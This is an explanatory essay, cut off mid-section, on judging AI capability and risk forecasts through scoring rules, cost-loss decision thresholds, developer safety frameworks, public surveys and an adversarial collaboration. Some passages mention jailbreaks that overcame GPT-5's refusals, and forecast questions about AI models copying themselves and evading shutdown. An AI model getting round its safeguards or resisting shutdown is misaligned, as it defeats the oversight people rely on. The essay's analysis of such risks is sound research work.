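# Evaluating forecasts of AI capabilities and risks when the people who rely on them weigh errors differently

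## What AI forecasts are, who uses them and how they can be wrong

An AI forecast is a prediction of what AI systems will be able to do by some future date, or what will happen because of them. It usually includes a number, such as a test score, a year or a probability. AI researchers, company leaders, survey respondents and superforecasters all make such forecasts. Superforecasters are generalists with a record of high accuracy, mostly on short-term geopolitical questions. AI systems now make such forecasts too, and come close to skilled human forecasters, according to Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026).

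Developers, regulators and the public often rely on the same AI forecasts, but they use them to make different decisions and stand to lose different things when a forecast is wrong. So whether a forecaster is good enough to rely on depends partly on who is using the forecasts.

### Kinds of forecast

The easiest forecasts to check are those of benchmark scores by a given date. A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks on which researchers compare AI models. The AI Digest, an online publication about AI, surveyed 421 people on how AI would progress during 2025, and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, later reviewed the results. One question was about Cybench, whose tasks come from professional cybersecurity competitions. The best score at the time of the survey was 35%. The median forecast for the end of the year was 62%, which was too low, as the outcome was 82%. The median forecast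 was too high for SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems for a model to fix. It was 88%, and the outcome was 80.9%.

Other forecasts give the date of a milestone, which depends heavily on how the milestone is defined. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers a standing panel's answers on when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will exist. AGI was defined as a commercially available system that beats a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median year is 2050. Quoting the year alone overstates the experts' confidence, because the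 two answers together imply roughly a 40% chance by 2050.

A third kind of question concerns risk tiers, which are levels of dangerous capability that trigger set safeguards. Developers of the most capable models define these tiers in the safety frameworks they publish. OpenAI's 2023 framework had four. The AI Digest asked how likely it was that the company's rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks would rise from medium to high during 2025. High meant, among other things, that a model could give anyone with basic training in a relevant field meaningfully better help in creating such a threat. The median answer was 30%, and the rating did go up.

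Finally, some forecasts estimate the chance of a harm. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters estimated the risk in 2028 of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert put the risk at 0.3%, or 1.5% if an AI model could match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. The higher figure is a conditional forecast, which gives the probability of an outcome if some action is taken or some event occurs. Most participants expected the condition to be met after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model met it by April 2025.

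Forecasters can also express predictions of scores and dates as probabilities. Instead of predicting the best Cybench score, they can give the probability that it will pass 75% by 31 December. Similarly, a median year is the date by which the forecaster gives the milestone an even chance of happening. Probabilities like these are useful because most methods for grading forecasts deal with events that either happen or do not.

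### What each party decides

Developers have to decide when to start building safeguards and whether to release a finished model. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that several companies released new models in 2025 with extra safeguards because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. A company can only do this if the safeguards are ready when the test results come in, so someone has to foresee that they will be needed. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, developers also forecast when their own models will reach higher risk tiers.

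Regulators decide when to require a safeguard and when to restrict a model or some use of it. Bengio and colleagues say that regulators face an "evidence dilemma", in which acting too early may entrench measures that do not work and waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) recommend different timing for different policies. They advise basing security policy on the shorter of the plausible timelines, because being caught unprepared by a dangerous capability would be far worse than building the means to test for it too soon. They think help for workers can wait until effects on jobs are visible, provided that retraining programmes and unemployment insurance, which take years to set up, already exist.

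Members of the public decide which policies to support and how to prepare for changes at work, including what to study, whether to retrain and how long to count on their present job. Many make these decisions expecting slower progress than specialists do. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel also forecast when an AI model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median superforecaster gave 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037.

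### When a forecast counts as wrong

No one can grade a forecast until its question has been resolved, which means settled by fixed criteria once the outcome is known. Some questions can't be resolved. The AI Digest asked whether OpenAI's rating for persuasion risk would rise, and the median forecast was 40%. OpenAI then removed the category from its framework, so the organisers couldn't resolve the question either way.

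Users' errors are distinct from forecasters' errors because they depend on what the user did. A false alarm is acting on a forecast event that does not happen, and a missed event is failing to act before an event that does happen. Suppose two health agencies read the same 30% forecast that OpenAI's biological and chemical rating would rise. One considers 30% high enough to act on and prepares, while the other takes it to mean "probably not" and waits. The rating did rise, so the agency that waited would have a missed event. Had the rating stayed at medium, the agency that prepared would have had a false alarm.

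We can't tell from the outcome alone whether the 30% forecast was wrong. A forecaster who gives 30% expects such events to happen about three times in ten, and this may have been one of the three. A single outcome can refute only a forecast of 0% or 100%. The rise is still weak evidence in favour of the 60% forecast, since it was twice as likely if the true chance was 60% as if it was 30%.

Epoch AI nonetheless concluded that respondents had underestimated this risk, based on both the outcome and the reasons some respondents gave. Those respondents did not expect models to give non-experts meaningful help, which turned out to be wrong. When forecasters give reasons, an evaluator can learn more from one question than from the probability alone.

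If a forecaster gives no reasons, judging their probabilities takes many questions. Forecasts are calibrated when events happen about as often as the stated probabilities imply, so about 20% of the events given a 20% chance should happen. Suppose a forecaster gave 30% to each of ten events and six of them happened. A calibrated forecaster would see six or more only about one time in twenty, so there would be reason to suspect poor calibration. This calculation assumes that the ten events are independent, but events in AI often are not, because one strong new model can change the answers to several questions at once.

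Calibration is also not enough by itself. If a fifth of all the questions resolve "yes", a forecaster who answers 20% to every question is perfectly calibrated, but those answers don't help anyone tell the dangerous cases from the harmless ones.

### The Brier and logarithmic scores

A scoring rule turns a probability and an outcome into a grade. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers*, give the two most popular ones. Write $p$ for the stated probability and $y$ for the outcome, with $y = 1$ if the event happens and $y = 0$ if it does not. For a single question,

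$$\text{Brier score} = (p - y)^2$$

$$\text{logarithmic score} = -y \ln p - (1 - y)\ln(1 - p)$$

The evaluator averages the results over all questions, and lower is better. The second formula looks heavier than it is. One of its two terms is always zero, and what remains is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. A forecast of 30% scores as follows:

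| | Event happens | Event does not happen |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score | (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49 | (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09 |
| Logarithmic score | −ln 0.3 = 1.20 | −ln 0.7 = 0.36 |

For comparison, a forecast of 50% gets a Brier score of 0.25 and a logarithmic score of 0.69 whatever happens.

Both are proper scoring rules, which means that forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. Under the Brier score, someone who thinks an event is 30% likely and reports 30% has an expected score of 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.21. Reporting 50% or 10% instead would worsen it to 0.25. Some natural-looking rules, such as scoring by the distance between $p$ and $y$, lack this property. Under that rule, the same person would have an expected score of 0.42 for reporting 30% and 0.30 for reporting 0%, so forecasters would do best to report 0% for any danger they thought less than 50% likely.

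The AI Digest's three tier questions are too few to reveal much about forecasting skill. Besides the 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, the median respondent gave 60% to a rise in OpenAI's cybersecurity rating and 65% to a rise in its rating for model autonomy. All three ratings went up. Treated as a single forecaster's answers, the medians have an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than saying 50% each time. Even a whole tournament season can be too short to compare forecasters. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, found a team of ten professional forecasters ahead of a team of the ten best AI bots by a margin far too small to distinguish from chance.

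### Why a good average can hide bad advice

Even over a long record, a forecaster's average score doesn't measure how well the forecasts serve a particular user's decisions. Suppose forecasters A and B answer the same twenty questions, each about whether some dangerous capability will appear within a year, and in two cases it does. A says 5% every time. B says 40% for ten of the questions, including the two that come true, and 5% for the rest. A has the better average Brier score, 0.093 against 0.101.

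An agency for which a missed event is ten times as bad as a false alarm should act on any probability above about 9%, its decision threshold. With A as its adviser, the agency never acts and misses both events, which is as bad as twenty false alarms. With B, it acts ten times, is ready for both events and has eight false alarms. B is a much better adviser than A for this agency, despite its worse score.

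A can also be the better forecast to follow. If a missed event is only twice as bad as a false alarm for a company, it should act when the forecast probability is above one third. Following B still gives it eight false alarms, while the errors from following A are as bad as four false alarms.

### Disagreeing about the odds and disagreeing about the errors

The agency and the company could accept all of B's probabilities and still act differently, because they disagree about which error is worse. People who argue about AI forecasts often confuse this kind of disagreement with one about how likely something is.

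A dispute of November 2026 was almost entirely about how likely an event was, and hardly at all about which error would be worse. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development much. The term means roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers with no AI. *Quickly, There's No Time*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi), put the probability of the same event below 50%, though not far below. Lifland and colleagues still call for a pause or a slower pace, and Mowshowitz also wants more time.

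Sarma and colleagues describe the reverse case, in which a government official and a venture capitalist accept identical forecasts but reach different conclusions because they weigh security risks against the benefits of innovation differently. The argument for preparing early is that AGI could severely harm an unprepared society if it arrived in the early 2030s, whereas if it arrived only in 2050, the early spending would still have bought useful expertise and testing capacity. But money spent on speculative dangers is not available for present ones, and poorly designed rules can favour large incumbents and discourage research. These drawbacks are easy to overlook because nobody can count innovations that were never pursued. Sarma and colleagues also warn that appeals to catastrophe, taken to extremes, can justify almost any precaution. Some of the dispute is factual, such as how much a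 startup spends on compliance, but the rest is about values, and knowing how the forecasts turned out will not settle it.

An official who wants action may be tempted to call a 5% risk "likely", and a company that dreads delay may call it negligible. In both cases the description reflects which error the speaker most wants to avoid as well as the probability, so a user who weighs the errors differently can no longer trust it.

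To find out why two parties disagree about what to do, one can ask what each would do if both accepted the same risk estimate, say 5%. If they would still act differently, a better estimate of the danger will not resolve their disagreement. They may weigh the errors differently, or they may disagree about whether the proposed action would work. Forecasters can address the question of whether it would work by estimating the risk with and without it. In the biosecurity study, the median expert put the epidemic risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to synthesise influenza virus. The figure fell to 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models against jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) and the law required companies that make synthetic genetic material to screen customers and orders.

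An evaluator who wants to keep the weighing of errors separate from the estimates of probability does best to work in a fixed order. First, each party states how heavily it weighs each kind of error, before anyone looks at the forecasters' results, because a party that has seen the results can choose weights that suit the forecaster it prefers. The evaluator then sets the questions and the criteria for resolving them, chooses a scoring rule that fits the stated weights, and compares forecasters on the same questions at the users' own thresholds. After that, the evaluator reads the wider track record and asks how far it generalises, since, as Sarma and colleagues point out, a forecaster can be well calibrated on short-term, well-specified questions and poorly calibrated on long-term, vague ones. Finally, the evaluator separately considers harms so rare that they leave almost no record, and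 forecasters who have a stake in the answer or whose forecasts may change it.

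## Turning each party's error costs into a decision threshold

A party that fears missed events more than false alarms still needs a decision threshold, which is how likely an event must be before the party acts. Weather forecasters have a simple way to calculate this threshold from the cost of protection and what the user could lose without it, and the same method works for AI forecasts.

### The cost-loss model

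*Quantile forecast discrimination ability and value* (Ben Bouallègue, Pinson and Friederichs, 2018) sets out the standard derivation, known as the cost-loss model. A user must decide whether to protect against an event with probability $p$. Protection costs $C$ whether or not the event happens. An unprotected user loses $L$ if the event happens.

Someone who protects pays $C$ every time. Someone who does not protect pays $L$ if the event happens and nothing otherwise, which comes to $pL$ on average. Protecting is therefore the cheaper choice when

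$$C < pL, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p > \frac{C}{L}.$$

If it costs £10 to prevent a loss of £100, the user should act on any probability above 10%.

Starting from the costs of the two errors gives the same answer. A false alarm costs $C$, because the user paid for protection and would have lost nothing without it. A missed event costs $L - C$ and not the full $L$, because the unprotected user at least saved the price of protection. So

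$$\frac{\text{cost of a false alarm}}{\text{cost of a false alarm} + \text{cost of a missed event}} = \frac{C}{C + (L - C)} = \frac{C}{L}.$$

The second form is useful when nobody can estimate the harm in money. A party only has to say how many times worse a missed event would be than a false alarm. If it says nine times, its threshold is 1/(1 + 9), or 10%.

These thresholds assume that the forecaster's stated probabilities match actual frequencies. If the events to which a forecaster gives 10% actually happen 20% of the time, a user with a threshold of 20% should act when that forecaster says 10%. Ben Bouallègue and colleagues' general rule is to set the threshold at the stated probability that corresponds to an actual frequency of $C/L$. Finding that probability requires a long record of past forecasts, which weather services have but most AI forecasters do not.

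### Safeguards that only partly work

The basic model assumes that protection prevents the whole loss. Suppose that it prevents only a fraction $e$. The protected user then pays $C$ and still expects to lose $(1 - e)pL$, so protecting is worthwhile when

$$C + (1 - e)pL < pL, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p > \frac{C}{eL}.$$

A safeguard that costs a tenth of the loss and prevents half of it has a threshold of 20%, twice that of a perfect safeguard at the same price. If $C$ is larger than $eL$, the threshold is above 100%, so the safeguard is never worth buying.

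In the Forecasting Research Institute's biosecurity study, the median expert's risk estimate falls from 1.25% to 0.4% with a package of jailbreak protection and compulsory screening, so $e$ is roughly two thirds. The package makes an epidemic less likely, not less deadly, but the expected loss falls by the same proportion. Because the probability falls by 0.85 percentage points, anyone who accepts both estimates should want the package if it costs less than 0.85% of what the epidemic would cost.

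Such estimates of $e$ are also forecasts, and they can be too optimistic. According to *As Government Splits on AI Rules, New Report Reveals Critical Gaps*, a press release in Journal of Cyber Policy, the UK's AI Security Institute found several jailbreaks that overcame the refusals built into OpenAI's GPT-5. This is a reason to lower $e$ for such safeguards, though we can't infer from it by how much.

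### An invented case: preparing for a higher risk tier

Suppose forecasters give a developer's next model a 15% chance of reaching a higher risk tier. Is it worth preparing that tier's safeguards now? The error costs below are invented, and we assume the safeguards are fully effective.

| Party | False alarm : missed event | Decision threshold | Choice at 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 1 : 3 | 25% | Wait |
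| Regulator | 1 : 9 | 10% | Prepare |
| Exposed public | 1 : 49 | 2% | Prepare |

None of the three parties in the table disputes the 15%. If they all learned that the safeguards would prevent only half the loss, their thresholds would double to 50%, 20% and 4%, and the regulator would switch to waiting.

A party with a low threshold will have many false alarms. Nine in ten events that a calibrated forecaster puts at 10% do not happen, so a regulator that acts on such forecasts will usually be responding to a false alarm. It still breaks even by its own weights, because it considers one missed event as bad as nine false alarms. Critics who count only the false alarms would wrongly conclude that it was acting irrationally.

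Developers do not always have the highest threshold, and the public does not always have the lowest. Suppose that preparing the safeguards would delay a model that speeds up medical research. For patients waiting for a treatment, a false alarm might then be 21 times as bad as the table assumes. With a missed event still at 49, their threshold would be 21/70, or 30%, which is higher than the developer's. If courts could hold a developer liable for the damage, it might consider a missed event 99 times as bad as a false alarm, and should then act at 1%. The public is also more than one party, since it includes both the patients and the people most exposed to an attack.

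### Finding out what the errors cost

Real error costs are hard to find, even in weather forecasting. Raeth and Ludwig (2026), in *Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill*, looked for weather-dependent decisions with a written cost function, a formula that gives the cost of each action under each outcome. They found none, and suggest that such formulas may be too commercially or politically sensitive to publish. They invented plausible ones instead, but note that methods from economics and insurance can produce real ones when enough is known about the user. For AI, an evaluator can look for evidence of error costs in parties' promises, actions and survey answers.

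At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, 16 AI companies committed to defining the level at which a risk becomes intolerable, and 27 nations and the European Union made a similar commitment (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025, *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*). They could define that level with a risk threshold, which limits the probability of a given harm. *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, gives the example of a cap on how many percentage points an AI system may add to the chance that criminals cause a certain amount of economic damage. A limit like this implies how a party weighs the two kinds of error. A party that acts once a harm is more than 1% likely is behaving as if a missed event were 99 times as bad as a false alarm.

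The more popular approach is to define capability thresholds, which mark where each risk tier begins. *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* considers these less principled but easier to evaluate. They reveal less about error costs because they don't specify how likely it must be that a model has crossed the threshold before the developer acts. In August 2025, *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* still described it as unclear which thresholds would be appropriate and how to set them.

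### What developers did in 2025

Anthropic had a policy that dealt with this gap by requiring stricter safeguards if a model reached a capability threshold or if the company had not yet established that the model was far enough below it. In May 2025 the company applied its ASL-3 standard, which combines measures against misuse with tighter security against model theft, to its Claude Opus 4 model. The relevant threshold was the ability to significantly help people with a basic scientific or technical background make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had decided in advance to apply the standard to the next model that became its most advanced, even if it had not determined that the protections were necessary.

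OpenAI made a similar choice that July. It treated its ChatGPT agent as "High" for biological and chemical risk, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm. Google's warning in August was more limited. According to the press release in Journal of Cyber Policy, the company said Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had enough knowledge of some stages of making such weapons to reach an "early alert" level.

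Outsiders can infer something about the companies' error costs from these decisions only if they know how likely each company thought it was that its model had crossed the line. Suppose Anthropic put that probability at 20%. Acting would then imply that it considered a missed event at least four times as bad as a false alarm. If it put the probability at 60%, the same decision would be consistent with considering a missed event somewhat less bad than a false alarm.

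Anthropic's reasons also suggest that a false alarm would not have wasted everything it put into the safeguards. It wanted to be ready before the protections became compulsory, and it expected to need practice in refining them. It would have gained both benefits even if the model turned out to be below the threshold. So the company may have acted as much because a false alarm would do it little harm as because it feared a catastrophe, and it doesn't follow that it would delay a release for a year on the same evidence.

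### How much risk the public accepts

In the Survey Assessing Risks from Artificial Intelligence, 933 Australians answered direct questions in 2025 about how much AI risk is acceptable. Noetel (2026) reports in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* that 80% would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to reduce the risk of a catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%. A majority would accept a delay of 50 years. Half would refuse a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and living 20 years longer.

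The cost-loss model turns these answers into limits on error costs. The ten-year delay lowers the probability of a catastrophe by 4.5 percentage points, so people who support it are treating its cost as less than 4.5% of the loss from a catastrophe. People who refuse the 1% gamble are treating the benefits they give up as worth less than about 1% of that loss, so their threshold for forgoing such a technology is below 1%. The other half of the sample may have a higher threshold, which would be a large difference within a single public.

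The survey's best-known result, that 94% of respondents expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation, is less informative because the question included nothing they would have to give up. Even the questions about delay are limited, because respondents were not going to bear the downsides they accepted. Noetel, who worked on the survey, also uses the results to argue for regulation.

The answers a survey offers also affect its results. In Minderoo's *AI attitudes report February 2026* (2026), a survey for a campaign on AI safety, 69% of Australians chose strict rules over minimal ones when those were the only options. When respondents could choose a balance between safety and innovation, that was the most popular answer.

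A threshold inferred from one decision may not apply to another. In five studies with 2,147 participants in the United States and China, *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* found that people estimated a 5% risk of extinction from any cause this century. They wanted society to spend far more on preventing it, but thought the risk would have to be around 30% before prevention should become the highest priority. These views are consistent, because putting prevention ahead of everything else requires giving up much more than increasing its budget does.

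### A precedent in drug approval

Medical statisticians have gone further than anyone in AI policy in deriving a regulator's rule from the harm each kind of error does. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) relies on clinical trials that conventionally allow an ineffective drug a 2.5% chance of passing, whatever the disease. Approving a drug that doesn't work is a false alarm, and rejecting one that does is a missed event. *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019) calculates which false-alarm rate would do patients the least expected harm. For pancreatic cancer, which had no existing therapy, the rate was between 23.9% and 27.8%, so the standard rule was much too strict. For prostate cancer it was between 1.2% and 1.5%, which made the standard rule too lax.

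An earlier working paper of the same title, by Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), explains how they obtained the error costs. They measured harm on a scale from 0 (full health) to 1 (death). For approving an ineffective drug, they used the average burden of side effects from medical treatment, which was 0.07. For rejecting an effective drug, they used the burden of the disease, based on deaths and years lived with disability. This was 0.71 for pancreatic cancer and 0.05 for prostate cancer.

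These costs imply different decision thresholds. A regulator should approve a drug for pancreatic cancer once it is more than about 9% likely to work (0.07/0.78), but a drug for prostate cancer only if it is more than about 58% likely to work (0.07/0.12). The published error rates instead measure the chance that an ineffective drug passes. Calculating them from the thresholds also requires the size of the trial and the odds, before testing, that the drug works. Montazerhodjat and Lo set those odds at even.

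They also ran the calculation backwards and found that the conventional 2.5% would be justified for a disease with a burden of only 0.02 to 0.04 and about 15,000 to 25,000 patients. An evaluator could do the same with a rule for AI models by working out which error costs would make the rule optimal and asking whether anyone would defend those costs.

Changing an approval rule can also change which drugs companies submit. *Incentive-Theoretic Bayesian Inference for Collaborative Science* (2023) considers a company that knows its drug is unpromising. If a trial costs 5% of what the company would earn from approval, then testing ineffective drugs is profitable on average under any rule that approves more than 5% of them. A regulator that relaxed its rule to help desperate patients might then receive mostly worthless candidates. The calculation by Isakov and colleagues does not account for this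 response.

The FDA has since become more flexible. *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials* (2026) describes draft guidance that lets the agency agree, in specific contexts, to trial designs not tied to a fixed false-positive rate. The sponsor must justify the design by other measures and show how it performs across a range of scenarios.

### Costs that fall on other people

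The model gives each party the best rule for its own costs, but those costs may leave out most of the harm. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged AI users and the general public most vulnerable to AI risks, but assigned most of the responsibility for dealing with those risks to developers and governance bodies. Suppose safeguards cost a developer 1 unit, and an incident would cost the developer 4 units and everyone else 46. Counting only its own losses, the developer should act once the probability of an incident reaches 25% (1/4). Counting everyone's, it should act at 2% (1/50). This could explain the whole gap between the developer and the public in the invented case, without any difference in values. Liability law can narrow the gap by making the developer pay for more of the harm.

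Regulators also have private error costs. FEE's *A Deadly Caution* (2015), a column by an economist, argues that the FDA has reason to be overcautious because newspapers report on the victims of a bad drug, while those who die for lack of a good one lie in an "invisible graveyard". If that is right, a regulator's past decisions reveal its own error costs, and an evaluator who wants the public's needs another source. The incentive may work differently for AI. A major attack that used an AI model would be very visible, but a company's move abroad might be too, although research that never took place would not be.

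### Irreversible losses and the option to wait

The rule $p > C/L$ minimises a user's average expense over many decisions. A farmer who applies it every spring can accept losing one crop if the rule saves money over the years. A society that suffers an irreversible catastrophe has no later decisions over which to average the loss. The formula still applies if $L$ includes everything the catastrophe would destroy. But as $L$ grows, the threshold shrinks towards zero, and a small error in estimating a tiny probability can change the decision. People disagree about whether anyone can estimate such probabilities well enough.

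The model also treats the decision as now or never, when a party can often wait for better evidence. In the invented case, the regulator has $C = 1$, $L = 10$ and a forecast of 15%, so preparing now costs 1 and never preparing has an expected cost of 1.5. Suppose a test due in six months will show whether the AI model reaches the higher tier, and there would still be a 50% chance of getting the safeguards ready in time. Waiting then has an expected cost of 0.15 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 10), or about 0.83, so it is the best choice. If the chance of being ready in time were only 25%, waiting would cost about 1.16 and the regulator should prepare at once. Long preparation times are therefore a reason to act on weak evidence, and tests that give early warning are valuable partly because they make it safer to wait.

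Gathering more evidence can do harm by delaying a decision. Montazerhodjat and Lo assumed that each extra trial participant slightly delays getting an effective drug to everyone who needs it. Partly for this reason, the best trial size they calculated was 1,027 patients per arm for a pancreatic cancer drug and 2,414 for a prostate cancer drug.

### When the costs are only roughly known

Most parties can give only a range for their error costs. A regulator might believe that a missed event is between 9 and 49 times as bad as a false alarm, which puts its threshold between 2% and 10%. It should act on a forecast of 15% and wait on a forecast of 1%, and it needs to think harder about its costs only if the forecast falls between 2% and 10%. An evaluator can compare forecasters across the whole range, and some scoring rules do this by averaging over many thresholds.

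If the regulator needs a single threshold, it should average the costs rather than the thresholds. If it considers the two ends of its range equally likely, the average cost of a missed event is 29 times that of a false alarm, which gives a threshold of 1/30, or about 3%. Averaging the thresholds of 2% and 10% would give 6%, which is too high because it understates how much the worse possibility matters.

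### Who has to prove what

Many arguments about AI policy concern the burden of proof, or what should happen when nobody can establish whether a model is dangerous. On the precautionary view, uncertainty is a reason for safeguards, and those who create a risk should have to show that it is acceptably small. Anthropic's policy applied this rule to the company's own models by requiring safeguards until the company had ruled out the need for them. Noetel wants governments to require safety testing and independent audits, as they do for aircraft and medicines.

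The opposing view is that those who want to restrict AI must first justify the restriction. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue from the legitimacy of government that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. The need for justification is greater when a restriction burdens some people more than others, as limits on the open release of AI models would burden those who benefit from them. They therefore hold forecasts that would support restrictions to a stricter standard than forecasts that would not. They do not object to companies using such forecasts for their own decisions, and they think governments can use forecasts of AI milestones for less drastic measures, such as preparing for economic disruption.

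Part of this disagreement fits the cost-loss model. Someone who would restrict an AI model only if it were 90% likely to be dangerous is treating a needless restriction as nine times as bad as a missed danger. Such a demand for proof looks hard to defend when the possible harm is a large epidemic, and much easier to defend when the harm is modest and the restriction would be hard to undo. But the argument from legitimacy can't be reduced to a ratio, because it concerns what a government owes the people it restricts. Defenders of precaution can make a similar argument on behalf of people exposed to a risk they never agreed to bear.

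Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that make sense under a wide range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. A reader of their essay fairly replied that the risk could also be high, so the policies should do some good in that case too. Better testing and incident reporting may well be justified even if the risk is negligible, because they are cheap and help with ordinary faults, but if the risk is high they may prevent only a small part of the loss. Stopping development might prevent much more of it, but would be very hard to justify if the risk turned out to be negligible.

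## Choosing the questions and settling the outcomes

A forecast question is useful for a party's decision only if at least one possible answer would move the party's estimate across its decision threshold. Such questions are often hard to resolve, so an evaluator has to balance a question's relevance to the decision against how clearly its outcome can be settled.

### Questions that could change a decision

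The value of information is how much learning an answer lowers the expected loss from a decision. It equals the expected loss if we decide now minus the expected loss if we decide after learning the answer.

Take the regulator in the invented case, which puts the chance of the higher tier at 15% and should therefore prepare now, at a cost of 1, rather than risk a loss of 10. Suppose it could first learn whether the model beats human experts on a laboratory test, which it considers 20% likely. If the model does, the chance of reaching the tier rises to 55%, and if not, it falls to 5%. The regulator would prepare after the first result, at a cost of 1. After the second it would not, and its expected loss would be 0.05 × 10 = 0.5. Deciding after the answer therefore has an expected cost of

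$$0.2 \times 1 + 0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.6.$$

The answer is worth 0.4, or 40% of the cost of preparing, as long as it arrives in time to act on. The same answer is worth less to the other two parties:

| Party | Decision threshold | Cost of deciding now | Cost of deciding after the answer | Value of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 25% | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Regulator | 10% | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
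| Exposed public | 2% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

The exposed public would want the safeguards even if the chance fell to 5%, so the test result can't change what the public should do. A different question might help the public, but only if one of the possible answers would bring the chance below 2%. A question whose answers would move the regulator's estimate only to 12% or 18% is no use to the regulator, however closely it relates to the danger.

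One way to choose questions that matter is to start from the decisions the forecasts will inform. Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments agree in advance on events that would make them reconsider their plans, such as AI systems completing multi-week software projects on their own. A forecast of such an event is useful because the government has already said what it would do if it happened.

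### The search for questions that would move both sides

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the most thorough attempt to find questions that could settle a dispute about AI. In April and May 2023 they ran an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to identify the evidence that would change their minds. The 22 participants disagreed about the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The eleven "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the field, and the eleven "skeptical" ones were nine superforecasters and two domain experts.

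After eight weeks of reading, forecasting and video calls, the two groups were still far apart. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, and the skeptical group's rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Even this change had little to do with the debate. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates credited the attention AI had begun to get from policymakers and the public after the release of GPT-4. Misunderstanding was probably not the main obstacle, as each side could summarise the other's arguments well.

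The participants and organisers proposed about 250 ideas for "cruxes", near-term questions whose answers would change people's estimates of the long-term risk. The organisers turned the best into 33 questions that participants answered in about ten minutes each and four that took about an hour each. All but one were to resolve by about 2030. Participants estimated how likely a "yes" was and how likely they would consider a catastrophe if the answer were "yes".

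Rosenberg and colleagues measured a question's value of information by how much its answer should improve a participant's logarithmic score on the catastrophe question. In one example, Alice puts the risk of catastrophe at 20%. She gives a 35% chance that AI will show by 2030 that it can copy itself and avoid shutdown. Her estimate would rise to 28% if that happened and fall to 15.7% if it didn't. The answer would give her only about 2% of the information she would get from learning whether the catastrophe happens, yet the question is about as informative as the concerned group's best ones.

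Each group expected to learn most from people it already trusted. The most informative question for the concerned group was whether at least three of five named researchers on AI alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) would halve their risk estimates. For the skeptics, it was whether the median superforecaster's risk estimate would rise to 5% or more. Six questions would not have changed the median participant's risk estimate in either group. They included whether US economic growth would average at least 4% a year up to 2030 and whether the US government would require testing of AI systems before deployment.

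The question expected to reduce disagreement between opponents the most was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, or a similar body would conclude by the end of 2030 that the best models could plan their own replication, acquire resources and evade shutdown. The median pair of opponents were 22.7 percentage points apart, and learning the answer should narrow that gap by about 5% on average, or roughly one point. A "yes" would widen the gap to about 30 points, because the concerned member would become much more worried and the skeptic hardly at all. A "no" would narrow it, because the concerned member would become less worried.

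These results are less discouraging than they look. The Forecasting Research Institute points out that people who disagree a lot are unlikely to have a single question that would greatly reduce their disagreement, since if they did they would already disagree less. The study also measured changes in belief, and a small change can matter more to a decision than a large one. The median skeptic would move from 0.1% to 1% if METR found the dangerous capabilities, which would change the choice of any party with a threshold between those figures. A party with a threshold of 0.05% should already act on either group's estimate, so closing the gap between the groups would not affect its decision. One skeptic similarly saw no reason for policy to treat a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity differently from a 25% chance.

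### Benchmarks, real-world effects and declared tiers

A question can resolve on a test result, on an effect in the world or on a developer's announcement that a model has reached a risk tier. Test results are usually the easiest to check, but they can be very different from what users of the forecast want to know.

*Will there be Human-machine intelligence parity before 2040?* (Anthony, 2016) is one of the best-known questions on the forecasting site Metaculus. By November 2025, about 2,800 people had made forecasts, and the site's forecast was 96%. An exam settles the question, and its rules appear in *Human-machine intelligence parity achieved before 2030*, a Manifold prediction market with an earlier deadline. For two hours, three expert interviewers ask the same questions of a machine and three graduate students, one each in physics, mathematics and computer science. The interviewers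 choose questions that favour the students, and everyone may use the internet.

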